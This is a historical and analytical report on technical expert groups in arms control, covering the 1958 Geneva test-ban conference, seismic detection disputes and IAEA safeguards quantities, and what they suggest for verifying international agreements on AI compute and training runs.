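# Technical expert groups in arms control negotiations and their lessons for verifying AI agreements

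## What a technical expert group does in arms control

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and a state that signs one usually wants a way to check whether the others are complying. Working out whether such a check is possible takes seismologists, chemists, physicists and engineers as well as diplomats. A technical expert group is a group of such specialists that advises negotiators or a treaty organisation on technical questions. The political body that creates the group gives it a mandate, which is a written description of its task. The group has no power to negotiate. It studies a subject and makes recommendations to the body that created it, a practice common across the United Nations system, according to *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a briefing from VERTIC, a London research organisation.

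Three institutions recur in the history of these groups. The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, is the standing forum where states negotiate global disarmament treaties. It decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, runs safeguards, a system of accounting, inspection and analysis to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and sends inspectors to chemical sites.

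### Verification in four steps

Verification is how parties to an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Monitoring is the collection of data for that judgement. *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a United Nations report by a panel of government experts, covers both in one definition, in which parties gather, collate and analyse information to judge compliance. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compares verification to counting one's change in a shop. It is meant to catch violations, deter them, and give honest parties some confidence in each other. The work has four steps.

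A technical expert group defines what counts as a violation. A ban on "large" explosions has to state a yield, or there is nothing definite to check. The definition also has to refer to something that inspectors or satellites can count. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein et al., 2026) points out that past treaties between Washington and Moscow counted mainly missiles, submarines and bombers, and counted warheads only indirectly, through accounting rules. The negotiators wanted to prevent a surprise first strike, and a warhead in storage could not take part in one. The seriousness of a violation also depends on the treaty's limit. Hiding 10 percent of an arsenal means hiding 400 warheads if the limit is 4,000 and ten if it is 100, but the ten are the more serious breach because the other side has so few of its own. If the limit is zero, one or two hidden warheads would be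 enough to matter.

A technical expert group looks for a measurable sign of the weapon or activity that an agreement restricts. An underground explosion shakes the ground. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off neutrons and gamma rays that a detector can pick up from a few metres away. Missile silos show up in satellite images, so a state can count them with its own satellites and sensors (its "national technical means") without entering the other's territory. Some violations leave no such sign. The 2007 panel warned that inspectors may be unable to detect the purchase of equipment with both civilian and military uses, or to confirm that it is illicit. In other cases the sign exists but the inspected state will not show it, because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets (the "transparency-security trade-off").

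**A technical expert group sets detection and false-alarm levels.** Detection probability is the chance that a verification system notices a violation of a given size, and the false alarm rate is the chance that it signals a violation when there is none. Making a system more sensitive normally raises both. Secrecy complicates the choice, as Mayhew and colleagues show with a proposed instrument for confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead. The instrument accepts the object if its radiation readings fall within an agreed range. If the range is too wide, a cheater can build a fake from other radioactive material, but if it is too narrow, the readings may reveal the warhead's design. Cost also limits verification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors generally carry out regular inspections no more than three times in ten years. Expense was also the main reason the United States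 and Russia let START I, an elaborate arms treaty, lapse in 2009 and negotiated a less demanding one.

An international agency may collect and analyse the data and report an anomaly, but the 2007 panel placed final responsibility for assessing compliance with the states party to the agreement. The practical reason is that an anomaly can come from a broken instrument, a government that misread its obligations or deliberate cheating, and each calls for a different response, from a quiet request for clarification to a complaint to the UN Security Council.

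### Technical questions and political ones

A technical team can estimate what a network of sensors is able to detect, and a second team with the same data and assumptions should reach much the same answer. How much certainty is enough is a political question, and there is no reason to expect two governments to agree on it. According to Mayhew and colleagues, each state decides for itself what counts as an "acceptable" chance of detection and a "significant" violation, and the parties then negotiate a working compromise. Because complete confidence is unattainable, negotiators look for sufficient confidence, which depends on the stakes, the other side's record and relations between the parties.

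One kind of question easily leads to the other, as an invented example shows. Two rival states are considering a ban on underground tests of a new bomb, and they ask a joint group of seismologists whether twenty stations could detect a test. The seismologists say it depends on the setting. A sensitive setting would catch 90 percent of tests and raise thirty false alarms a year, while a cautious one would catch 60 percent and raise two. That answer is technical, but the chairman of the talks then asks which setting is adequate, which is not a purely technical question.

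A seismologist who recommends the cautious setting, which detects 60 percent of tests, is making a judgement outside seismology. If a cheat needs five tests to perfect the bomb, and the network's chance of catching each one is independent of the others, the probability that all five escape is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent. If one test is enough, the probability is 40 percent. Whether 60 percent detection is adequate therefore depends on how many tests make a usable weapon, which is a military judgement, and on how much risk a government will accept. The sensitive setting cuts the chance of missing a single test to 10 percent, but it also produces thirty suspicious events a year between countries that already distrust each other.

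Governments can also use the numbers selectively to argue for or against the ban without falsifying anything. A government that opposes the ban can demand 99 percent detection of every single test and truthfully announce that the experts found the network incapable of it. A government that supports the ban can ask only about five-test programmes. Even the technical estimates rest on an assumption about behaviour, because the figures would fall if a cheating state muffled the blast, and seismologists have to guess how much effort it would put into doing so.

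Experts can guard against this by reporting the whole range of settings, with the assumptions behind each, without saying which is best. This is hard when their mandate is to judge whether a system would be "adequate". They also cannot confine politics to the final step. Mayhew and colleagues treat the choice of measuring equipment as something the parties negotiate, because each side worries about hidden functions and tampering. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a study of verification between the superpowers, Krass grants that invention or money can solve some of the problems, but judges the hardest ones to be political and psychological.

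### Four ways of bringing experts in

Governments have consulted scientists through four main arrangements: a one-off conference before talks, a long-running group alongside a negotiating forum, experts within the negotiation, and a standing adviser to a treaty body. The choice of arrangement affects what the experts are free to conclude.

A one-off conference of experts assesses whether a ban could be verified before governments commit to negotiating it. The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts did this for a ban on nuclear tests. Each government picked its own delegation and received the report. The UN's nearest equivalent today is the group of governmental experts (GGE), a temporary study group whose members the Secretary-General appoints and whose report usually goes to the General Assembly. GGE members often sit in a personal capacity, but in practice they may not be independent of their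 governments. In the group that wrote the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023), 19 of the 25 countries were represented by people from foreign ministries or diplomatic missions.

That group decided by consensus, so where members disagreed, its report attributes one view to "some Experts" and another to "other Experts". For instance, some thought IAEA safeguards were a useful model for checking nuclear disarmament, and others called them inapplicable. The report does not show how many experts held each view or which view had better evidence. Consensus can also be slow. The 2007 panel held its last session in August 2006 but did not agree on its text until the following June, when the contents were ten months old.

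The General Assembly has loosened the consensus rule for its next group, the Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. Under the resolution reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Secretary-General selects 21 members for their technical expertise from among states' nominees, and they serve in a personal capacity. They are to seek consensus, but dissenting members may include separate views in the report to the Assembly. This should make it easier to publish inconvenient findings, though it also lets a member loyal to the government that nominated them put its objections on record.

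A long-running expert group attached to a negotiating forum has more time and a narrower subject than a one-off conference. The model is the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), which worked in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 on monitoring a nuclear test ban. Governments chose and sent its members, so they were national participants rather than independent advisers, and the group reported directly to the Conference on Disarmament. Ola Dahlman, a Swedish scientist who chaired the group, thinks this formal link was valuable because it made governments more willing to send people and to pay for stations and tests. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, also stresses that taking part did not commit anyone to negotiate. In such a group, the need for political agreement first limits the mandate. The GSE could study only seismology for political reasons,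 whatever other methods had to offer. Within its mandate, though, a group with years to work can sometimes settle an argument by building and testing the disputed system, while a one-off conference can only bargain over the wording.

Experts inside the negotiation belong to the national delegations. Each government appoints its own experts, who speak for it and advise the head of delegation, often in secret. They are not strictly an expert group, because they serve one side and may help to bargain. Their work appears in the treaty, for example in the 74 pages of inspection procedures attached to START I. There may be no joint scientific report for a consensus rule to weaken, but the parties must still agree on the procedures. One delegation can therefore trade away a sound method for something else, and outsiders may never learn why it was dropped.

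A standing adviser serves a treaty that already exists. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) has 25 members. The organisation's Director-General appoints them from states' nominees after consulting the states. Under the terms of reference in OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), members serve as individuals for three-year terms, no more than two in a row, and must disclose any activity that might affect their impartiality. The Director-General can add temporary working groups, which bring in outside specialists to address a single question. Reports go to the Director-General, who uses them to advise the member states. Board members may seek agreement among themselves, but governments do not have to approve the findings line by line, as they do in practice when their own officials write a consensus report. The drawback is that the board works at a distance from governments, which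 can accept its advice without acting on it.

Governments also disagree about whether experts should start work before there is a treaty to verify. Dahlman concludes from the GSE that early preparation is possible and useful. In the United Nations group of 2023, some members argued that looking for gaps in verification methods makes sense only once an agreement has fixed the parties' rights and obligations. The Russian Federation has since pointed out, in a submission to the UN, that the group never reached consensus on the value of advance work. The objection is stronger for some subjects than others. Seismologists could begin early because seismic waves travel through rock the same way whatever a treaty says, but how close an inspector may stand to a warhead depends almost entirely on what the parties have agreed.

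### Why AI agreements raise the same question

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence use a few technical terms. A current AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model performs well on a large body of data. This process is called a training run, and using the finished model to produce answers or actions is called inference. Both need compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs occupy thousands of chips for months. The resulting weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training.

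A rule might require developers to test, before wide release, whether their most powerful models can help with weapons of mass destruction. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that states may refuse such limits if they cannot tell whether their rivals observe them, because a state that held back alone could fall behind. They say inspectors would have to confirm both that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules and that nobody is running undeclared ones in a hidden data centre or on scattered chips. IAEA inspectors have the same two tasks when they check whether a state's declaration is correct and complete.

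The four steps apply fairly easily to AI agreements. The violation might be a training run above an agreed number of operations without the required tests. Measurable signs could include a data centre's power use or the traffic between its chips. Detection and false-alarm levels are harder to state, because engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the tools that Baker and colleagues describe. Governments would still have to decide what to do about a suspicious reading.

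Defining a violation may be the most difficult part. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified rule, such as a ceiling on training operations or a maximum score on a risk test, might fail to address the danger that prompted it. The missile treaties also counted a proxy for what governments feared, but that proxy was closely tied to the danger, because a warhead could not arrive in a surprise attack without a missile, submarine or bomber to carry it. Researchers are still studying how closely a model's danger is related to the number of operations used to train it, so experts advising on an AI agreement would have to help decide what to prohibit as well as how to detect it.

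## 1958 to 1963: the Geneva Conference of Experts and the limits of early test-ban science

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out whether violations of a ban on nuclear tests could be detected. Public pressure for a ban came mainly from fear of the radioactive fallout that American and Soviet tests had spread through the atmosphere. Tests in the open air were comparatively easy to detect from a distance because they gave off debris, sound waves and a pulse of radio energy. But in September 1957 the United States had fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot under the Nevada desert and the first test whose radioactive products stayed entirely below ground. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Distant instruments could detect such a test only by the shaking of the ground.

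### Detecting an event and identifying it

An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out a pulse of pressure called a P-wave, which travels through the Earth much as sound travels through air. P-waves are the fastest seismic waves, so they reach stations first. If enough stations record the arrival time, seismologists can calculate where the wave began. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, note that until 1963 experts trying to tell explosions from earthquakes considered almost only P-waves.

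Detection means picking an explosion's seismic pulse out of the constant background trembling of the ground and matching the signals that different stations receive from the same event. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, first announced that instruments had detected the Rainier test no farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. But that record shows many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours. An observer in Alaska who did not already know when the test took place would have had little reason to single out its signal.

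Identification means deciding whether the source was an explosion or an earthquake. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves about as large as Rainier's. In 1958 the experts accepted only one method of telling the two apart, which was the direction of the "first motion". An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so at some stations the ground first moves down.

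A clear downward movement at one station was therefore enough to identify an event as an earthquake. If every station recorded an upward movement, the event remained suspicious but could still be an earthquake, because a missing or noisy station might have recorded a downward one. The first movement is also faint, so identification needed a stronger event than detection. The United States later built a station at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, to the Geneva specifications. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), American scientists thought the station could locate 1-kiloton events more than 2,000 miles away but could begin to identify events only as they approached 5 kilotons.

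### Seven weeks in Geneva

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The United States was about to begin its own series. President Eisenhower responded by proposing the technical talks that became the Geneva conference, describing them as "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant that the talks would establish whether a treaty was feasible. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed most of the American scientists involved, write that Washington also wanted to blunt public criticism of its summer tests.

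The West sent a single team from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. James Fisk led it, and the other American members were Robert Bacher, who moderately favoured a ban, and Ernest Lawrence, who opposed one and fell ill during the conference. The Soviet bloc sent separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov headed the Soviet group, which included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

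Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told the American experts to treat their job as purely scientific and said he did not expect them to need political guidance. But they lacked the most important instruction, which was how small an explosion the system must be able to detect. Several scientists had urged the administration to decide this, but nobody in Washington had done so. When the National Security Council discussed a ban that April, it spent about forty minutes on the military balance and about five on detection. The delegates had to choose a threshold themselves, which meant also choosing how much military risk to accept.

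The size of the network depended on that choice. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 control posts, with existing earthquake stations helping to detect underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 posts, because at least five stations had to record a clear first motion. William Penney, the head of the British group, offered a compromise that raised the threshold to 5 kilotons and cut the number of posts to about a quarter of the American figure.

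The final report recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and about ten ships. The experts expected this network to identify about 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to explosions of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100. If those were the remaining 10 percent, the two sides were assuming totals of 200 and 1,000 such earthquakes a year, a large disagreement that the report left unresolved. At 1 kiloton the network would identify only a small share of events, and random inspections would have to deter cheating.

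The Soviet delegates made large concessions to get this report. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account for American intelligence officers, lists sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 control posts inside the country and the principle of on-site inspection. Scoville concluded that the Soviet Union had no plans to cheat, since its delegates had pressed for a system sensitive to 1 kiloton and a country planning to cheat would have preferred a less sensitive one. The conference did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to one, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

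The experts based all their underground estimates on Rainier, a single 1.7-kiloton explosion in one kind of rock, and extrapolated from it to other yields and to the rest of the world. Their report mentioned the system's limitations, but as Jacobson and Stein point out, percentages and numbers of posts can look more certain than the evidence justifies. On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed negotiations and offered to suspend American tests for a year once they began. The diplomats who met on 31 October took the experts' network as their starting point.

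### Hardtack II, the Berkner panel and the big hole

Earlier that October the United States had carried out Hardtack II, a series of Nevada tests that included several underground shots. The most useful records came from Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at about 20. Senior officials reviewed the results on 30 December. The Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the seismic signal was about 60 percent as large as expected from Rainier, and that the first motion was also fainter. The experts' conclusions about 5 kilotons now applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". Fisk told the meeting that the ability to detect explosions had hardly changed and that the main loss was in the ability to identify them. He also warned that further tests might raise or lower the estimates.

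By a rough calculation, modest corrections could quadruple the threshold. Seismic magnitude is logarithmic, with each unit representing a tenfold change in wave size, so a signal at 60 percent of its expected strength registers about 0.2 of a unit lower. American seismologists had also decided that the first motion had to be three times the background noise instead of twice, which raised the required magnitude by almost another 0.2. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, was apparently using the formula m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y, where m is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons. On that formula, making up the combined 0.4 of a unit requires four times the yield, or 20 kilotons instead of 5.

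The American negotiators gave the Soviet delegation the news on 5 January 1959. Romney then told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year looked like 5-kiloton explosions, instead of 20 to 100, and that 100 to 500 of them were in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the figure for those two countries was about zero. According to Richards and Zavales, Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the sensitivity of the network and the strength of the signal from a given explosion. Each mistake made monitoring look harder.

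James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a panel under Lloyd Berkner to see whether better equipment could fix the Geneva system without more staffed posts. In March 1959 the panel reported that it could. Using a hundred seismometers at each post instead of ten would make the first motion of a seismic wave easier to read, and unstaffed stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 percent of 1-kiloton events. These changes would require many more instruments on Soviet soil. The panel also proposed spending about $18 million a year on seismology, which had been getting about $0.7 million from the US government.

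The same month, Albert Latter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US military, issued a paper on "decoupling", a way to hide a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that the surrounding rock shakes much less. They calculated that a sufficiently large cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. Decoupling was also difficult in practice. The United States planned a cavity for a decoupled test of only 100 tons, and by 1965 had spent over $3.2 million without starting to build it, though a shortage of funds caused part of the delay.

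### Technical Working Group 2

In November 1959 the three governments sent their scientists back to Geneva to discuss the new data. The American members of Technical Working Group 2 had instructions to update the 1958 estimates. Fedorov wanted to preserve them because they were the technical basis for a treaty, and he treated the earlier report almost as a legal text. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the discussions from the verbatim records.

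The Soviet scientists objected that the American seismograph did not meet the 1958 specification, though Fisk replied that no existing instrument did. They also wanted to discard readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, a "shadow zone" where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves. Excluding those readings raised the average magnitude of Blanca from 4.8 to 5.1 and made explosions look easier to monitor. There was a seismological case for treating the zone separately, but the Americans regarded the exclusion as a way to get rid of inconvenient data.

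These choices produced two formulas for the same handful of explosions. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y. At 20 kilotons the results differ by only about 0.1 of a magnitude, but at 1 kiloton the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the lower American figure led to a much higher count of earthquakes above the level of a 1-kiloton test. The Americans counted 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviet scientists' final count was 3,000. The two sides disagreed most about the smallest explosions, for which they had the least evidence. Later measurements put a 1-kiloton shot in Nevada at about 3.9, midway between the two formulas. They put one at the main Soviet test site at about 4.45, which meant the Soviet scientists had underestimated how visible their own country's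 tests would be.

The group also failed to agree on decoupling. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented the theory with Latter, who opposed one. The Soviet delegates asked why anyone who wanted an agreement would spend time inventing ways to break it. They eventually accepted that decoupling could work in theory, but not in practice. The group ended in December without a joint conclusion, and its report included separate Soviet, British and American annexes.

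Barth found that the scientists in these disputes divided strictly by nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere or that the Americans had orders to disagree. The data were ambiguous enough that honest people could read them the way their governments needed. Jacobson and Stein call the group's task "obviously impossible", because the governments had asked it to resolve the quarrel that was blocking the negotiations.

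### More detection, more suspects

In February 1960 the United States tried to avoid the dispute by proposing to ban only underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which it equated with about 20 kilotons, and to allow roughly 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and rejected the inspection quota. In May it shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which set back the talks. It resumed testing in September 1961.

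The American Gnome test in December 1961 showed that errors in seismic estimates could keep a nuclear explosion from being inspected. Seismologists recorded the shot, fired in a New Mexico salt bed, as far away as Japan and Sweden. But the location they estimated from the seismic data was far enough off that the actual site fell outside the area inspectors could have searched under the rules then proposed. The data also put the explosion's depth at about 130 kilometres when it was about 350 metres, so those rules would have classified it as an earthquake.

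In March 1962, American and British specialists met to agree on what seismology could do. The Department of State (1962) cabled their conclusions to its delegation in Geneva. The table compares their estimates with the 20 inspections a year that Washington had been asking for.

| Monitoring system | Smallest magnitude detected in the USSR | Shallow Soviet events detected a year | Share that 20 inspections could cover |
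|---|---|---|---|
| Western stations outside the USSR, 1962 | 4.75 | about 125 | 16% |
| The same, improved by 1965 | 4.2 | about 300 | 7% |
| Proposed Geneva network, not before 1965 | 3.75 | about 1,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold by one unit would have covered tests of about a kiloton, but it would also have produced eight times as many events to sort. Stations inside the Soviet Union would have helped identify some of these as earthquakes, so the number of events that remained suspicious would have grown by less. Even then, the specialists saw no way to prove from seismic evidence alone that a given event was an explosion. The Department of State expected the British to use the paper to argue for relying on national systems, and told its own delegation that the paper gave no reason to change the American position.

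Earlier American estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. By the end of the summer, American officials had used newer data from Project Vela, the research programme that followed the Berkner report, to cut the estimated number of shallow events above magnitude 4.75 to about 40 a year. They thought 10 to 15 of these would remain unidentified.

### Three inspections or seven

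The United States could now ask for fewer inspections, and its demand fell from 20 a year to between eight and ten, then to seven by early 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three. With 10 to 15 unidentified events a year, seven inspections would have covered roughly half to two-thirds of them, and three would have covered a fifth to a third. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes both sides' numbers as political judgements that no technical expert had supplied.

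Neither government could compromise easily. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even seven inspections too few to deter cheating, and a treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) quotes his later explanation that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In June 1963 he withdrew the offer of inspections, and in July he said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

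American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963. Frank Press, the only seismologist in the American delegation, asked to see his Soviet counterparts and was told they were all out of town or busy. Ten days later the negotiators initialled a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders. The treaty has no verification provisions because each side could watch for the banned tests with its national technical means. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

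### Thin data or unwanted ban

Weak science did the most damage in 1958 and 1959. The experts had recommended one network with one threshold, so every correction to the seismology looked like an American retreat from what had been agreed. Jacobson and Stein think the experts' technical work was about as good as the knowledge of the time allowed, but they criticize the report for committing Washington to a particular system before it had decided what it needed, and for making it harder to trade, say, more control posts for fewer inspections. The scientists learned from this. In the summer of 1959, Technical Working Group 1, which had the narrower subject of tests at high altitude and in space, offered several alternative systems in more careful language and reached agreement.

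There is also good evidence that opponents used the uncertainty. Within weeks of Hardtack II, the Atomic Energy Commission was citing the new data as grounds to ban only atmospheric tests and postpone a ban on the others. Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a ban, argued that secret underground testing made a comprehensive treaty unworkable. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs said that American superiority required tests "in all environments", an objection that better detection could not have answered. But the problem was real, because the signals from Hardtack II were weaker than expected, and Bethe defended the decoupling theory although it weakened the case for the ban he supported.

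By 1963, political opposition on both sides was probably a larger obstacle to a comprehensive test ban than scientific uncertainty. In 1962 and 1963, better data reduced the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes by more than half, and Washington cut its demand for inspections by almost two-thirds, yet the Joint Chiefs still objected and Khrushchev still refused. Jacobson and Stein doubt that the Senate would have approved the comprehensive treaty even if Moscow had accepted it.

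Better science might still have removed one of the objections. The United States wanted inspectors because seismologists could not reliably identify explosions from a distance, and in 1963 researchers were just finding a way to do so by comparing two kinds of seismic wave. When an earthquake and an explosion produce fast waves of the same size, the earthquake generally produces much larger surface waves, which spread along the outside of the Earth. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the Geneva network. A treaty that needed few or no inspectors would have been easier for Khrushchev to sign, though no more attractive to the Joint Chiefs. The Group of Scientific Experts later had years to test a network before negotiators had to rely on it.

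## 1970 to 1990: turning nuclear safeguards into numbers

In 1963 the negotiators avoided the problem of inspection by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, had to deal with inspection. The treaty's members, apart from the five states that already had nuclear weapons, promised not to acquire them but could still build nuclear power stations. A power reactor produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for bombs. The treaty therefore required the states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

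IAEA inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. The early inspection agreements covered particular plants or shipments, and most existed because the exporting country had insisted on them. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, the IAEA still had no model for inspecting a whole country's nuclear industry.

### The Safeguards Committee

In April 1970 the IAEA's Board of Governors, through which a few dozen member states run the agency, set up a committee to draft a model agreement. Any member state could attend, and 40 to 50 usually did. The committee held 82 sessions in Vienna between June 1970 and March 1971. Its delegates negotiated for their governments, so it was not a technical expert group, although specialists worked alongside it.

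In *Safeguards*, a 1971 collection of articles by five participants, Ungerer describes how far apart the delegations were. States with little nuclear industry wanted a quick result, and some of their allies would happily have kept the existing rules. States with large industries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would not ratify it until they knew what inspection would involve. They worried about trade secrets and about competing with firms in the nuclear-weapon states, which did not have to accept inspectors. States outside the treaty mostly wanted to avoid paying. The industrial states, including West Germany and Japan, had a strong bargaining position because the treaty was worth much less without the countries best able to build a bomb.

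The Board approved the model agreement in April 1971, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/153. Each state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check them with independent measurements. On routine visits, the inspectors go only to "strategic points" agreed with the state, where material is easiest to measure or watch. The agreement also limits their time, from one visit a year at a small research reactor to several person-years at a commercial reprocessing plant, which chemically extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. A state can reject individual inspectors.

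INFCIRC/153 set the objective of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence of diversion by the risk of early detection. It did not specify how many kilograms were significant, how many days were timely or how high the risk of detection should be. Ryukichi Imai, a participant from the Japan Atomic Power Company, wrote in the same collection that the technical experts and IAEA staff had not had time to agree on what some of the principles meant. The vagueness probably also made agreement easier, since governments that would have fought over a number could all accept the word "significant".

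### SAGSI chooses the numbers

In 1975 the IAEA's Director General created the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI) to advise on technical questions. West Germany ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year and Japan followed in 1976, so inspectors would soon have to inspect much larger nuclear industries.

The group began with ten members and later grew to 17, according to *SAGSI*, an account by Carlson, a former chairman. The Director General chooses members from states' nominees, with their governments' consent. They serve as individuals for renewable three-year terms, but most work in their own countries' safeguards establishments. Carlson values the group partly as a "reality check for what Member States will accept", which goes beyond a purely technical role. SAGSI reports confidentially to the Director General and the IAEA's staff. The agency also gave the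 Board outlines of the group's work until 1989.

SAGSI decided that the objective needed four numbers: a significant quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability. It submitted its estimates in 1977. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

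A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a state could possibly make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium match estimates in a 1967 United Nations report. Low-enriched or natural uranium needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, so its figure is higher.

To set detection times, SAGSI estimated how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb, assuming everything else was ready. It advised detecting a diversion within a time of the same order of magnitude, which the IAEA took to mean one to three times the estimate. The table gives the timeliness goals the agency later adopted.

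| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | about 1 year | 1 year |

Cochran is puzzled that the goal for metal is a month when conversion takes at most ten days. The factor of three just about accounts for the difference, but with a one-month goal, a state could have its bomb parts weeks before inspectors noticed. Cochran also points out that even a month is too short for the IAEA to report to its Board and other governments to apply diplomatic pressure.

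The IAEA aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. In a booklet on the aims and limits of safeguards, it acknowledged that such figures "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and depended partly on policy (IAEA, 1983).

Unlike in 1958, governments signed the agreement first, and advisers then supplied numbers that the agency could revise without renegotiating it. But the states had not committed to allowing every inspection those numbers might require.

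### Material accountancy

In material accountancy, inspectors start with a plant's opening stock of nuclear material, add what it has received and subtract what it has shipped. They then measure what is actually there, and the difference between the two figures is the "material unaccounted for" (MUF). If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 120 kg left. If inspectors measure 117 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

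Those 3 kg may never have existed, because every measurement has some error. They may instead be stuck in the pipes or in a drum of hard-to-measure scrap, or somebody may have taken them. Nobody can tell from the accounts alone which explanation is right, so INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to state the limits of accuracy along with the MUF.

The method works best where material comes in separate pieces. At most reactors, inspectors can count and identify the fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that make up the core. A plant that handles powders, liquids or gases has to stop production and clean out its equipment to take a full inventory. The IAEA requires at least one inventory a year and regarded four as the practical maximum, but most operators resisted more than one or two.

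The agency relies on containment and surveillance between inventories. Inspectors put seals on stored material, and automatic cameras photograph the ponds that hold used fuel. In the early 1980s, inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months, often enough to meet the goal for used fuel.

### How many containers to check

Inspectors do not have to measure everything in a store. Suppose it holds N containers, a state has emptied d of them, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing the diversion. If they check n containers at random, each empty one escapes with a probability of about 1 − n/N. The probability that all of them escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

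n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

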